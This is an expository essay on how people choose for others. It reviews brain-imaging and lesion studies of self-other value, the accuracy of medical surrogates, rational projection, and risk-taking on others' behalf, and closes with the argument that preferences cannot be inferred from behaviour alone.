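This is a good argument against the version of the pleasure account in which the ventral area always registers what the participant would want for himself, but it is less effective against sympathy. If a participant was pleased in proportion to how well a choice suited his partner, his pleasure signal would also follow the partner's values. His own discount rate shouldn't affect that signal, because the money wasn't coming to him. Sympathy is still unlikely to be the complete explanation, since participants were following an instruction, gave up nothing, and knew that the partner would get some prize whatever they chose. A sharper test would have people choose for someone they dislike. The ventral signal should then shrink or reverse if it reflects pleasure on the partner's behalf, but stay the same if it is only used to make the choice.

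### Which half of the result holds up

The earlier sample of 19 people was small. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, Piva, Velnoskey and colleagues at Yale (2019) ran a nearly identical delayed-money task with 20 people, again pairing high discounters with low ones. They confirmed the ventral half of the earlier result. The ventral area's signal rose with the value difference that governed the choice, whether people were choosing for themselves or for a partner with different preferences.

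The dorsal half of the finding is much less secure. Piva and colleagues looked for the values that didn't govern the choice and found no sign of them in either area. When they then copied Nicolle and colleagues' 2012 analysis, a dorsal signal appeared. Their first analysis summarised each pair of options by a single number, the value of the chosen option minus that of the other. The 2012 analysis entered the two values separately and compared their effects, which also allows for how good the options are overall.

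The second analysis is at best a partial replication, though Piva and colleagues suggest that one could view it as a replication. The finding depended on the method of analysis, and the signal lay roughly 2.5 to 4 centimetres further back than the original. That put it near an area that Nicolle and colleagues had distinguished from their own because it responds to value in the opposite direction.

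Piva and colleagues tested more directly for shared machinery. Two tasks can activate the same area while using different neurons within it, so they trained a computer program on the fine-grained pattern of activity in a dorsal area. The program learned to tell easy choices, with a large value difference, from close ones. When trained on choices people made for themselves, it did better than chance on choices the same people made for others, and the reverse also worked. In ten people who also did a gambling task, a program trained on one task mostly worked on the other. The method failed in the ventral area, even though that area's overall signal tracked value.

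This suggests a common code for self and other, though perhaps not a code for value. Close choices are also harder, so the pattern might reflect the mental control they require. The overall value signals remained after the researchers controlled for response times, which is some evidence against the difficulty explanation. But participants had to wait five seconds before answering, so their response times may not show how hard each choice was. Piva and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

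They also found that the program carried over better between self and other in people who reported more antisocial attitudes (r = 0.40, 31 people). If the correlation is real, caring may depend more on keeping the other person distinct than on treating their values like one's own, but the sample is small and the finding is tentative.

### Codes for people and codes for problems

Some work still finds a division by person. Piva and colleagues cite research in which people learned which actions earned rewards for themselves or for someone else, and the value to oneself appeared ventrally and the value to the other dorsally. A larger study, *Basis functions for complex social decisions in dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Wittmann, Lin and colleagues, 2025), suggests how both kinds of division could exist together. The researchers scanned 56 people during a task about performance, not preferences.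 Participants saw scores from 0 to 6 for themselves, a partner and two opponents, in random order, and learned only afterwards which comparison to make: themselves against an opponent, their partner against an opponent, or team against team.

One could solve this by remembering four scores with a name attached to each. But three numbers are enough. Suppose the scores arrive in the order 5, 3, 2, 4. The three numbers are the differences between pairs of positions:

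- first and second minus third and fourth: 8 − 6 = 2
- first and third minus second and fourth: 7 − 7 = 0
- first and fourth minus second and third: 9 − 5 = 4

One of these always gives the team comparison. A person compares two individuals from opposite teams by combining two of these. For example, the first player beat the third by (2 + 4) / 2 = 3, which matches 5 − 2. The code is compressed because it drops the total of all four scores, which no decision in the task depends on.

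The signal in the dorsal area and the neighbouring cingulate cortex followed all three differences, not the total. In the same people, an area further forward and lower down tracked their own score when they judged themselves, and a more dorsal area tracked their partner's score when they judged their partner. Each score determined the decision being made at the time, so these areas divided by person and not by role. The ventromedial area followed the difference between the chosen and unchosen side, whichever team had produced it. Perhaps the brain separates information about people by person but uses one mechanism for everybody in the final comparison.

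Wittmann and colleagues saw a drawback of compression in people's behaviour. When people compared themselves with one opponent, a good score by their partner made them more likely to say that they had done better, even though the partner's score was irrelevant. In a separate experiment with 795 people, those who also had to compare teams showed more of this bias but were more accurate on the first decision of each trial, despite having less practice at judging individuals.

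None of this seems specific to thinking about people. When another 32 participants did the same task with counts of finger taps in place of players' scores, the leakage remained, but the advantage people had shown in judging their own score disappeared. The brain data are again correlational, and Wittmann and colleagues call the effects numerically small. Nobody has yet shown that the brain compresses two people's *preferences* in this way. Still, the leakage suggests that a dorsal signal that seems to be about a partner may represent a combination in which the partner is only one term.

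### Learning someone's preferences changes one's own

If the same neurons help to value things for oneself and for another, teaching them a new person's preferences might alter one's own. Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015), in *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, tested this with 27 people. Participants first made 100 choices between sooner and later money for themselves. They then chose for a partner, with feedback after each choice, until they were right 85 per cent of the time or had made 60 choices. Finally they alternated between choosing for themselves and for the partner. They believed that the partner was sitting in a neighbouring room, but it was a computer simulation whose discount rate the researchers had set well above or below the participant's own. The measure was

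shift = (log K after − log K before) / (log K of partner − log K before)

where the partner's K is the participant's estimate of it, as shown by his choices for the partner. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the participant has fully adopted what he takes to be the partner's rate.

With regular feedback, people's own preferences shifted towards their partner's (p = 0.006), but their estimates of the partner's preferences did not shift reliably towards their own. For example, someone with a discount rate (K) of 0.01 would give up £10 today for anything over £13 in 30 days. If he moved a fifth of the way, on a log scale, towards a partner with K = 0.1, his rate would rise to about 0.016 and he would want about £14.75.

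A wish to fit in doesn't easily explain the shift, because people's discount rates shifted just as reliably when they knew they were choosing for a computer. Garvert and colleagues also tested whether people had simply grown used to picking the later or the sooner option. They gave another group the same choices but showed each as a dot on a graph, with the delay on one axis and the ratio of the two amounts on the other. Participants learned to respond according to which side of an invisible line the dot fell on. They saw the same displays and pressed the same buttons but didn't need to work out what anyone would prefer, and their own discount rates didn't reliably change (p = 0.55). This group had 25 people, so the test could have missed a small shift. The researchers set the partner's preferences themselves, so the study provides experimental, not just correlational, evidence that learning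 those preferences affects people's own choices.

The evidence about what happens in the brain is weaker. Garvert and colleagues used repetition suppression, which relies on the fact that neurons tend to respond less the second time they are activated in quick succession. If a person rates an offer for himself straight after rating one for his partner, a smaller second response suggests that the two ratings use overlapping neurons. Another 27 people rated offers in the scanner for themselves, for a partner whose preferences they already knew, and for a new partner whose preferences they were still learning.

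If people start from their own preferences and gradually build a separate model of the new partner, the overlap between self and new partner should shrink as they learn. If the same neurons represent value whoever it is for, that overlap should grow as the two sets of preferences converge. The overlap grew in the medial prefrontal cortex, and it grew more than the overlap between self and the familiar partner did.

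People whose overlap grew more also shifted their preferences more towards the new partner's (r = 0.54), though with a sample this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Growth in the overlap didn't significantly predict changes in people's estimates of the familiar partner's preferences, but the two relationships didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that the link is specific to people's own preferences. Garvert and colleagues propose that surprise at the partner's choices changes the medial prefrontal neurons, which in turn changes the person's preferences. Their support for this is a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one effect passes through another. But all the brain measures in it are correlational, and the surprise signal they used, from the striatum, wasn't significant after correction for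 the number of places they had searched.

### A changed preference or a borrowed choice

Other groups have since found similar shifts. *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* (Lee and Chung, 2022) reviews studies in which people who had to predict others' decisions later changed their own, in gambles and moral choices as well as choices about delayed rewards. This makes the behavioural shift the best replicated finding here. The review also describes cases where preferences appear to stay fixed. When people only briefly see what someone else chose, the data fit better if that person's choice temporarily adds value to the option.

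There is a third possibility, in which a person keeps his preferences and sometimes acts on someone else's. Seon and Chung (2025), in *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, had 43 people gamble alone, learn the tastes of a cautious and a risk-loving partner, and then gamble again. On some of the later trials they believed that one of the partners would see what they chose. They became more cautious for the cautious observer, and somewhat bolder for the risk-loving one. The model that fitted best was a mixture:

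P(gamble) = (1 − ω) × P(own) + ω × P(partner)

P(own) is how likely the participant would be to gamble if he followed his own preferences, P(partner) is how likely he thinks the partner would be to gamble, and ω is the weight he gives the partner.

This differs from a changed preference mainly when the two people strongly disagree. Suppose a man would accept a gamble 1 per cent of the time and his partner 99 per cent of the time. At ω = 0.2, he accepts it about 21 per cent of the time. If his own attitude to risk had instead moved a little towards his partner's, he would still almost always refuse.

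When nobody was watching, participants gambled about as often as they had at the start. This is weak evidence that they had followed the partners' choices without changing their own preferences, because the influences of two partners with opposite tastes could have canceled out. Seon and Chung think their result differs from earlier ones because their participants were observed. Garvert's participants had no audience when they chose for themselves, and their discount rates still changed. The brain data, from 30 of the 43 participants, show only a correlation between the mixed probability and activity in the temporoparietal junction.

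### What damage to these areas does

Studying people with brain injuries can show whether a brain area matters for a task or is merely active during it. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025) tested 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex (an unusually large group for this kind of research), 17 with damage elsewhere and 71 with none. Participants made choices about delayed money for themselves, then learned the preferences of two simulated people, one with a discount rate ten times theirs and one with a tenth of it. After learning each person's preferences, they chose for themselves again.

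The patients could still learn what other people wanted. Those with medial prefrontal damage predicted the impulsive person's choices correctly 79 per cent of the time and the patient person's 80 per cent, against 81 and 85 per cent for people without injuries. Patients with damage elsewhere did about as well as those with medial prefrontal damage, so the small deficit may come from brain injury in general. The medial prefrontal injuries averaged only about 2 cubic centimetres, and the spared tissue may have been enough for the task. Even so, the result is good evidence that people can model another's preferences without this region fully intact.

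The damage affected how far people's own preferences moved. People with medial prefrontal injuries shifted more towards the impulsive person than uninjured people did (p = 0.007), but no more towards the patient one. They were also more open to influence overall than patients with injuries elsewhere. Su and colleagues mapped the injuries of the 26 patients who had met one person of each kind, and found that the impulsive person's extra influence was associated with damage to a dorsal area. The centre of that area is about 5 millimetres from the point where Nicolle and colleagues had found the partner's values represented while people chose for themselves.

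Imaging studies of conformity would suggest the reverse, because they link dorsal activity to going along with others, so damage there ought to make people more independent. Su and colleagues suggest that the area helps to keep one's own preferences distinct from a simulated person's, and that without it the two blur. This would fit the 2012 finding that the dorsal area holds the set of values that isn't in use. Su and colleagues also consider that damage may instead distort the error signals people learn from when someone else chooses differently.

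The map is based on few people. When Su and colleagues added patients with injuries elsewhere, for a total of 42, the dorsal area still appeared but shrank from 282 voxels (the map's small units of volume) to one. Their evidence on the ventral area is weaker, because damage there was associated with steeper discounting of one's own rewards only in an exploratory analysis with a looser statistical threshold.

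Injuries aren't randomly assigned either, and something that makes an injury more likely might also make a person impulsive. Su and colleagues reduced this risk by recruiting mostly patients with a burst aneurysm, which has little to do with character, and by including the group with injuries elsewhere. They also cite experiments that temporarily interfered with the dorsal area. Magnetic stimulation there disrupted people's distinction between self and other, and ultrasound made macaques rely too much on unreliable social information.

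The patients knew that their choices for the two strangers would affect no one, so they were predicting, with feedback to correct them, rather than deciding an outcome for another person.

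## How well people choose for others, and what they aim at

A man who brings home chocolate when his housemate wanted liquorice may have misjudged her taste, or he may have known what she wanted and decided that she shouldn't have it. Counting how often people's choices for others match the recipients' preferences can't distinguish the two cases, so some researchers ask people separately to predict what the recipient wants and to choose for them.

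### What a patient would have wanted

Doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer decide for themselves. If a patient hasn't appointed anyone to decide for them, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should decide as the patient would have. This standard is called substituted judgment.

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient what she wants, so they give hypothetical scenarios to people who can still answer and ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma and on a breathing machine for a few months after a stroke, and her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake. Researchers ask whether she would want the doctor to try to revive her if her heart stopped. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a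 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time.

Whether 68 per cent is good depends on how well someone could do without knowing the patient. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time, but a stranger who knows what most people want will usually do better. Shalowitz and colleagues used opinion surveys to write a rule that such a stranger could follow. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that both figures are higher than 68 because these scenarios were easier.

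Relatives' knowledge may still be useful. The rule is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, and a relative may recognise some of those patients while making mistakes about more typical ones. Finding out would require testing whether the rule and the relative together do better than the rule alone.

A study of hypothetical strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, gives more detail. Its 200 pairs considered four decisions about tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The table compares the surrogates with a rule that predicts the most popular answer for everyone. The last column is kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

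κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if surrogates gave the same number of yeses and noes but distributed them at random. The popular-answer figures and the middle two kappas are calculated from the study's counts.

| Decision | Surrogates correct | Popular answer correct | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
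| A procedure to remove the clot, or tPA | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| An ordinary randomised trial, or tPA | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| An adaptive trial, or tPA | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall, but on every decision they did worse than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody knows the most common answer until the patients have replied. The first row is also a poor test of what surrogates know, because only five patients refused tPA. The surrogates correctly predicted one of those refusals. The last row is more informative because patients were split 116 to 84, and there the surrogates did no better than chance.

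Newer work gives a similar overall figure. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 papers, 26 of which examined how well surrogates predict patients' wishes. The median accuracy was 71 per cent, and the middle half of the results lay between 64 and 75 per cent. The lowest and highest figures, 33 and 100 per cent, both came from one experiment with 14 pairs. Surrogates who had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. The video gave them no information about the patient's character, so some errors may occur because surrogates misunderstand the illness, even when they know the patient's preferences.

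Surrogates can also know what matters to someone without knowing how much. In another study that Clayton and colleagues review, 267 surrogates could generally tell which values were important to the patient, but they underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24 values. A surrogate who makes this mistake may choose the better of two treatments, then give it up too easily when it burdens the family.

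### Living together for years

People often misjudge even their own partner's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with what the partners reported. Respondents rated how important 11 things, such as not dying alone, were to their partner on a four-point scale. On average they chose their partner's exact answer for 5.1 of the 11, or 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. When an answer only had to fall in the correct half of the scale, the average rose to 8.6, or 78 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random answers. Percentages from studies with different numbers of possible answers therefore aren't directly comparable.

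Here too, predicting the most common answer for everyone is hard to beat. About 95 per cent of respondents said they would forgo life-prolonging measures if they lost the capacity to decide and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain it. Their partners were in the same survey, so predicting "forgo" for everyone should have been right about 95 per cent of the time. But respondents got no more than 81 per cent right on any question. Part of the gap may come from people who answered "don't know", which was an option on the treatment questions.

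More than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. They were right more often than the others, but Meier and colleagues worry that confident couples will see little reason to talk.

Evidence is mixed on whether talking with the patient makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that surrogates were no more accurate after explicit discussions, or when the patient had chosen them personally. Clayton and colleagues review a study of 300 pairs in which the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. Another study in their review, with 2,750 pairs, found no benefit from informal conversations or from formally appointing a surrogate. Perhaps only detailed conversations help, but people who have them may also differ in other ways. In the 300-pair study,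 surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatment had 0.41 times the odds of being right that other surrogates had, perhaps because their own experience shaped what they thought the patient would want.

Familiarity can even make predictions worse. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) asked couples to predict each other's taste in bedroom furniture. The couples had been together for more than two years on average, and according to CBS News, only half of them knew whose taste they were predicting. Everyone was predicting a partner's taste, so any difference between the groups can't be due to partners being harder to predict than strangers.

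Among participants who received feedback about what the other person thought of particular products, knowing that the person was their partner could reduce accuracy. Lerouge and Warlop concluded that people took in the feedback and adjusted how much they projected, but then relied on older, less informative beliefs about their partner instead of what they had just learned. Someone who works from stored facts can be expected to make this error, as when the man remembers that his housemate is "a chocolate person" and discounts the bag of liquorice she bought on Monday.

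Extra knowledge wouldn't have this effect on someone who followed Bayes' rule with accurate probabilities, because they would give old beliefs only as much weight as they deserved. People can use recent evidence well in simpler settings. *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences* reports two experiments in which people predicted others' next choices reasonably accurately from their earlier ones. Accuracy may also depend on what is being predicted. *Preference Prediction in Couples*, a study of partners' tastes in food, cites earlier research suggesting that likes are easier to predict than dislikes because likes tend to be less ambiguous.

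### When one's own taste is good evidence

Researchers often blame surrogates' errors on projection, in which people attribute their own preferences to someone else. In 1987, Stephen Hoch argued that projection can be rational. If two people's tastes are correlated, each person's taste is evidence about the other's, and someone with little other information should use it.

How far to project depends on the correlation, r. Suppose the man and the woman come from a population in which liquorice has a mean rating of m, and his ratings and hers have the same mean and variance. If he rates it x, his best estimate of her rating is

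m + r(x − m)

where "best" means having the smallest average squared error of any straight-line rule. Say m is 4, he rates liquorice 1, and r is 0.4. With no other information, he should estimate her rating at 4 + 0.4 × (1 − 4) = 2.8, which is 40 per cent of the way from the population mean to his own rating.

If he moves a fraction k of the distance, his average squared error is 1 − 2kr + k² times the variance of people's ratings. This is lowest when k equals r, so he should stop there.

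| How far he moves towards his own rating | His estimate of hers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| All the way | 1 | 1.20 |

If he projects completely, he does worse than if he ignores his own taste, because complete projection is better than none only when r is above 0.5. Projecting by the right amount helps modestly, reducing the squared error by 16 per cent.

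The relevant correlation, r, is between two people's differences from the average rating of each product. Nearly everyone likes chocolate more than cough syrup, so any two people's ratings of a long list of products will agree to some extent. The population mean already accounts for that agreement. If the man counts it again in r, he will project his own tastes too much.

The same formula works for yes-or-no questions, with the share of people who say yes as the mean. Suppose 70 per cent of patients want a treatment, r is 0.4, and a surrogate would refuse it herself. The probability that her patient wants it is 0.7 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.7) = 0.42, so she should predict a refusal. If 95 per cent of patients want it, the probability is 0.57, and she should predict that her patient wants it. A surrogate who always gives her own answer will be wrong more often than not in cases like the second, and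 would do better there by giving the popular answer.

Evidence about the particular person should gradually replace projection. Suppose the man vaguely remembers his housemate rating liquorice 9, and that such memories have an average squared error of 0.28 on the table's scale, unrelated to his other errors. His projected estimate of 2.8 has an average squared error of 0.84, so he should give the memory a weight of 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.28) = 0.75. His new estimate is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 7.45, and the weight on his own rating falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

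A correlation between people's own wishes and their predictions of others' wishes therefore doesn't show that they have made a mistake. Whether they have depends on how similar the two people's tastes are and what else the predictor knows. Anchoring is a mistake only if it leaves the prediction closer to the predictor's own taste than the evidence warrants.

### Predicting well and choosing less well

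To separate people's predictions from their choices, Smith and Krajbich (2020), in *Predicting and choosing for others*, taught participants the preferences of strangers. Participants first made 180 choices for themselves between options such as a sure $5 and an even chance of $10. For each of six strangers, they then watched 15 such choices and responded to 15 more on that person's behalf.

In the first experiment, 42 participants predicted the choices of six computer algorithms with different attitudes to risk, and were right 82 per cent of the time. The second experiment, with 162 participants, used six earlier participants in place of the algorithms. Participants with an incentive to be accurate were right about 80 per cent of the time, and those with an altruistic version of that incentive were right 81 per cent of the time. When the incentive depended on the outcome of the choice, 76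 per cent of participants' choices matched what the recipient would have chosen.

A drop from 80 to 76 per cent looks small. If people's predictions were right 80 per cent of the time, they would produce that drop by going against them at random in only about one choice in fifteen. Some of those choices would still be right, because the prediction was wrong.

The conditions differed much more on another measure. Smith and Krajbich estimated the risk attitude implied by each participant's responses and compared it with the recipient's actual attitude. The slopes relating the two were 0.81 and 0.78 in the accuracy conditions, so the predictions reflected most of the difference between more and less cautious recipients. The slope was 0.27 in the outcome condition, where participants treated cautious and adventurous recipients much more alike. This probably didn't reduce their accuracy much,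 because many gambles were so good or bad that most people would agree about them.

Participants' own preferences played a part in this. Accuracy fell reliably as the gap between participant and recipient grew, but only in the outcome condition. The researchers also tracked the computer mouse while participants made up their minds. The recipient's preferences affected the mouse's path earlier when participants were predicting than when they were choosing, while their own preferences and the options' expected values affected it earlier when they were choosing. Chicago Booth Review's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* (2023) describes participants who began moving towards the option they wanted themselves, then corrected towards the one the recipient would want.

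The influence of expected value suggests a second motive. Participants also tended to choose what they thought recipients *should* do to earn the most points. Someone who does this follows neither her own preferences nor the recipient's. If her recipient would rather have a sure $5 than a 50% chance of $12, she still takes the gamble for him because it is worth $6 on average.

### Being careful with other people's money

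Studies of risk illustrate why choices alone reveal little about what people think others want. Pavel Atanasov reviewed 18 of these studies, and Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) reprints his summary. Overall, people were slightly more cautious for others than for themselves, by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations when losses were possible, with no reliable difference when people could only gain.

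Fede, Jefferson and Romines (2026), in *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, found the opposite in 38 adults, who were more willing to risk losses for other people than for themselves. Participants chose between a sure 25 cents and an even chance of winning or losing $1 or $5. But in half the trials that put someone else's money at risk, the participant would keep any winnings. Selfishness could explain some of the extra risk-taking in those trials, even if participants knew that the other person would rather not gamble.

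People may also misjudge how willing others are to take risks. In three experiments in *A fundamental prediction error*, Hsee and Weber found that participants expected others to be more risk-seeking than themselves, even when they were paid for accurate predictions. The difference disappeared when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. Someone who takes more risks for an abstract stranger might therefore be trying to do what they think the stranger wants.

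People sometimes choose more cautiously for others than they predict those others would choose for themselves. *Do we make decisions for other people based on our predictions* reports three experiments on medical and financial choices. Participants' predictions helped to explain their choices for others, but the two differed on average. Participants who took high risks for themselves seemed unwilling to take them for someone else, perhaps because they feel that a loss is worse when someone else bears it and they are to blame.

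*Anti-social motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* (Olschewski, Dietsch and Ludvig, 2019) offers a less charitable explanation. Participants learned the odds by sampling each option. They were more cautious for others than for themselves only when the risky option had the higher expected value, so on average their caution cost the other person money. The researchers used separate choices to classify participants as pro-social or anti-social, and they attribute the extra caution to anti-social motives.

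### Presents

A present is a choice made for someone else, and the recipient can put a price on the result. If the man spends £20 on a scarf for which the woman would have paid £14, she would have been £6 better off, by her own valuation, with the cash. The economist Joel Waldfogel applied this kind of accounting to Christmas presents in 1993.

The £6 shortfall is an imperfect measure of how badly the man predicted her taste. If she values the scarf only as an object, she leaves out the pleasure of getting it from him. He may also know about things she doesn't. She might never have found the scarf herself, but come to value it at £30 after wearing it. And he may have chosen it because he thinks she should dress more warmly.

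Givers can also care for their own sake how a present is received. According to the title of a paper by Givi and Galak, which Smith and Krajbich cite, givers' "fears of getting it wrong" keep them from getting sentimental gifts right. Suppose a framed photograph has a 75 per cent chance of being worth 9 to the woman and a 25 per cent chance of being worth 1, while a box of chocolates is worth 6 for certain. The photograph has the higher expected value, at 7. A man who dreads watching her pretend to like it will still buy the chocolates. He has predicted her taste as well as he can and doesn't want to override it, but he is avoiding his own embarrassment.

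### Knowing what someone wants and declining to provide it

Some surrogates openly reject substituted judgment. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about computer programs that would predict a patient's wishes from data on similar people. Twenty-one liked the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use such a program because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common view in the interviews was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made.

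This attitude may be widespread. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates, mainly educated white women in the United States, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found relatives predicted more accurately when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. If that instruction improves accuracy, some of the errors in other studies probably came from people who were answering a different question, such as what would be best or what they would want themselves.

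*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* draws on interviews and tests with older couples, and reports that partners believed they should respect each other's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. For example, a woman may know that her husband would accept a dangerous operation and still be unable to consent to it for him. Differences in attitude to risk may explain some of the partners' inaccuracy in choosing for each other.

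Better information would help a surrogate who predicts the patient's preferences badly, but it wouldn't change the mind of one who puts her well-being first. Putting well-being first isn't obviously wrong, because a preference the patient stated years ago, in good health, may be a poor guide to life in a condition she had never experienced. But if she understood her condition and would still refuse treatment, the surrogate can't justify it by saying she would have wanted it.

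### Wishes that seem worthless

Suppose the woman moves abroad and asks the man to keep an old clock wound in a cellar that nobody visits. She will never check the clock, and she gets no pleasure from its running. He is certain that she wants this and that it does her no good. He has only five minutes, in which he could either wind the clock or write her a cheerful letter, which she would like but wants much less than the winding.

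One reason for him to wind the clock is that writing the letter would replace her ranking with his. Most people care about some things that look silly to others, and he would presumably want her to respect his oddities. The case for following her wish is stronger when the wish is admirable. If she asks him to spend her birthday money on disaster relief and he buys her a lavish dinner, she could reasonably be angry that he bought it for her sake.

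If there are facts about what is good for people, independent of what anyone wants, he can appeal to those facts to defend the letter or the dinner. Someone who thinks that values depend on people's own attitudes can't make that defense. He and she each have preferences about her life, and he has the money or the free time to act on his.

Complete deference has worse consequences, however. Suppose he weighs everyone's preferences by strength alone. If 1,000 people each have a preference of strength 0.1 for a stranger to suffer, and the stranger has a preference of strength 50 not to, the total favours the suffering by 100 to 50, even if none of the 1,000 ever learns what happened. He can exclude cruel preferences only by using his own values, because their strength doesn't distinguish them from other preferences. Weighing by strength alone would also require him to wind clocks in empty cellars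 instead of caring for the sick, if enough people wanted the clocks wound.

He would also have to decide whose preferences count. Under a loose enough definition, a thermostat set to 20 degrees prefers that temperature. If he counts only the preferences of beings with feelings, then a preference's moral importance depends partly on something other than the preference itself.

Between these extremes, he could give her only what she would rather have than nothing, and use his own judgement within that limit. The letter passes this test, and so does the dinner if she would prefer it to no present. Hiding her liquorice for the sake of her blood pressure fails. The test rules out forcing benefits on people, but still allows him to ignore most of what they ask for. A more generous helper would also follow her ranking whenever doing so required little of him and hurt nobody, and would give more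 weight to his own view of a wish's worth as the demands on him grew. He would wind the clock if it took five minutes, but wouldn't give up his holiday to do it.

A person's opinion of someone else's wish can change what he buys for her without changing his model of her preferences. Suppose the man multiplies each of the woman's ratings by a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far he endorses the wish. He thinks liquorice is bad for her and endorses that wish at 0.2, so its rating of 9 counts as 1.8. He fully endorses her wish for an apple, so its rating of 2 still counts as 2. If he is already at the shop, he buys the apple. She prefers it to nothing but rates it 7 points below the liquorice, and anyone who saw only the purchase would think he wrongly believed she loved apples.

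## Whether preferences can be recovered from behaviour

Someone who sees the man buy an apple can't tell what he thinks his housemate likes, and he can't tell what she likes from what she buys. Her purchases depend on how she ranks the snacks and on how she chooses given that ranking, but he sees only the purchases. Inverse planning by Bayes' rule helps only if he already knows roughly how people choose. If he has to infer both her tastes and her way of choosing, he can't work out what she wants from her behaviour, however long he watches.

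### Three explanations of the same purchases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by treating a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, a utility function that scores each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. If π is her actual policy, the pair fits her when

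p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the agent's policy, π, perfectly, so watching longer would teach him nothing more. He still can't recover the agent's reward function, R, because any reward function is compatible with π. The agent's planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, could be one that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

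Suppose the housemate always buys liquorice when the shop has it. Three simple pairs fit her.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Her ratings of liquorice and of anything else | What would satisfy her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquorice | Takes whatever she rates highest | 1 and 0 | Liquorice |
| To avoid liquorice | Takes whatever she rates lowest | −1 and 0 | Anything else |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | 0 and 0 | It makes no difference |

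The man can't settle the matter by asking her, because her answers are part of her policy too. If she reliably acted against her own interests, she would also say that she loved liquorice and thank him for bringing it. Her behaviour can't refute the habit explanation either. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes, a utility function that rates everything equally fits any behaviour, but only because it predicts nothing. In the last row of the table, the planner alone accounts for the behaviour.

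The top row becomes odd when extended to everything she does, although it looks like common sense. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, she gives a 1 to whatever she does and a 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake. If she buys a contaminated bag because she hasn't seen the recall notice, then under this version she wanted a contaminated bag. The natural explanation, that she wanted safe liquorice and didn't know about the recall, fits her behaviour equally well.

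A helper who picks the wrong explanation of someone's behaviour can do a lot of harm. Suppose a man can bring a woman either liquorice or chocolate, and her rating of each can be anywhere from −1 to 1. If he brings liquorice when she rates it −1 and chocolate 1, she ends up 2 points worse off than if he had brought chocolate. If he tosses a coin, her expected loss is at most 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that when any reward function is possible, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

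### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit their data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. This preference, known as Occam's razor, should rule out the perverse housemate, who sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

For any pair that fits her, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so a program for the pair needs only another line or so to become a program for the policy. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. But a few more lines can also turn the shortest program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs. For the habit, those lines would be "do whatever this program outputs, and rate everything 0". All three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits her can be. The proof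 requires a programming language in which those extra lines are short, since someone could invent a language that expresses any chosen explanation in one character.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the natural explanation is longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this effect as a bias has to include its size for each product, whereas the habit explanation doesn't, because it doesn't class any choice as biased.

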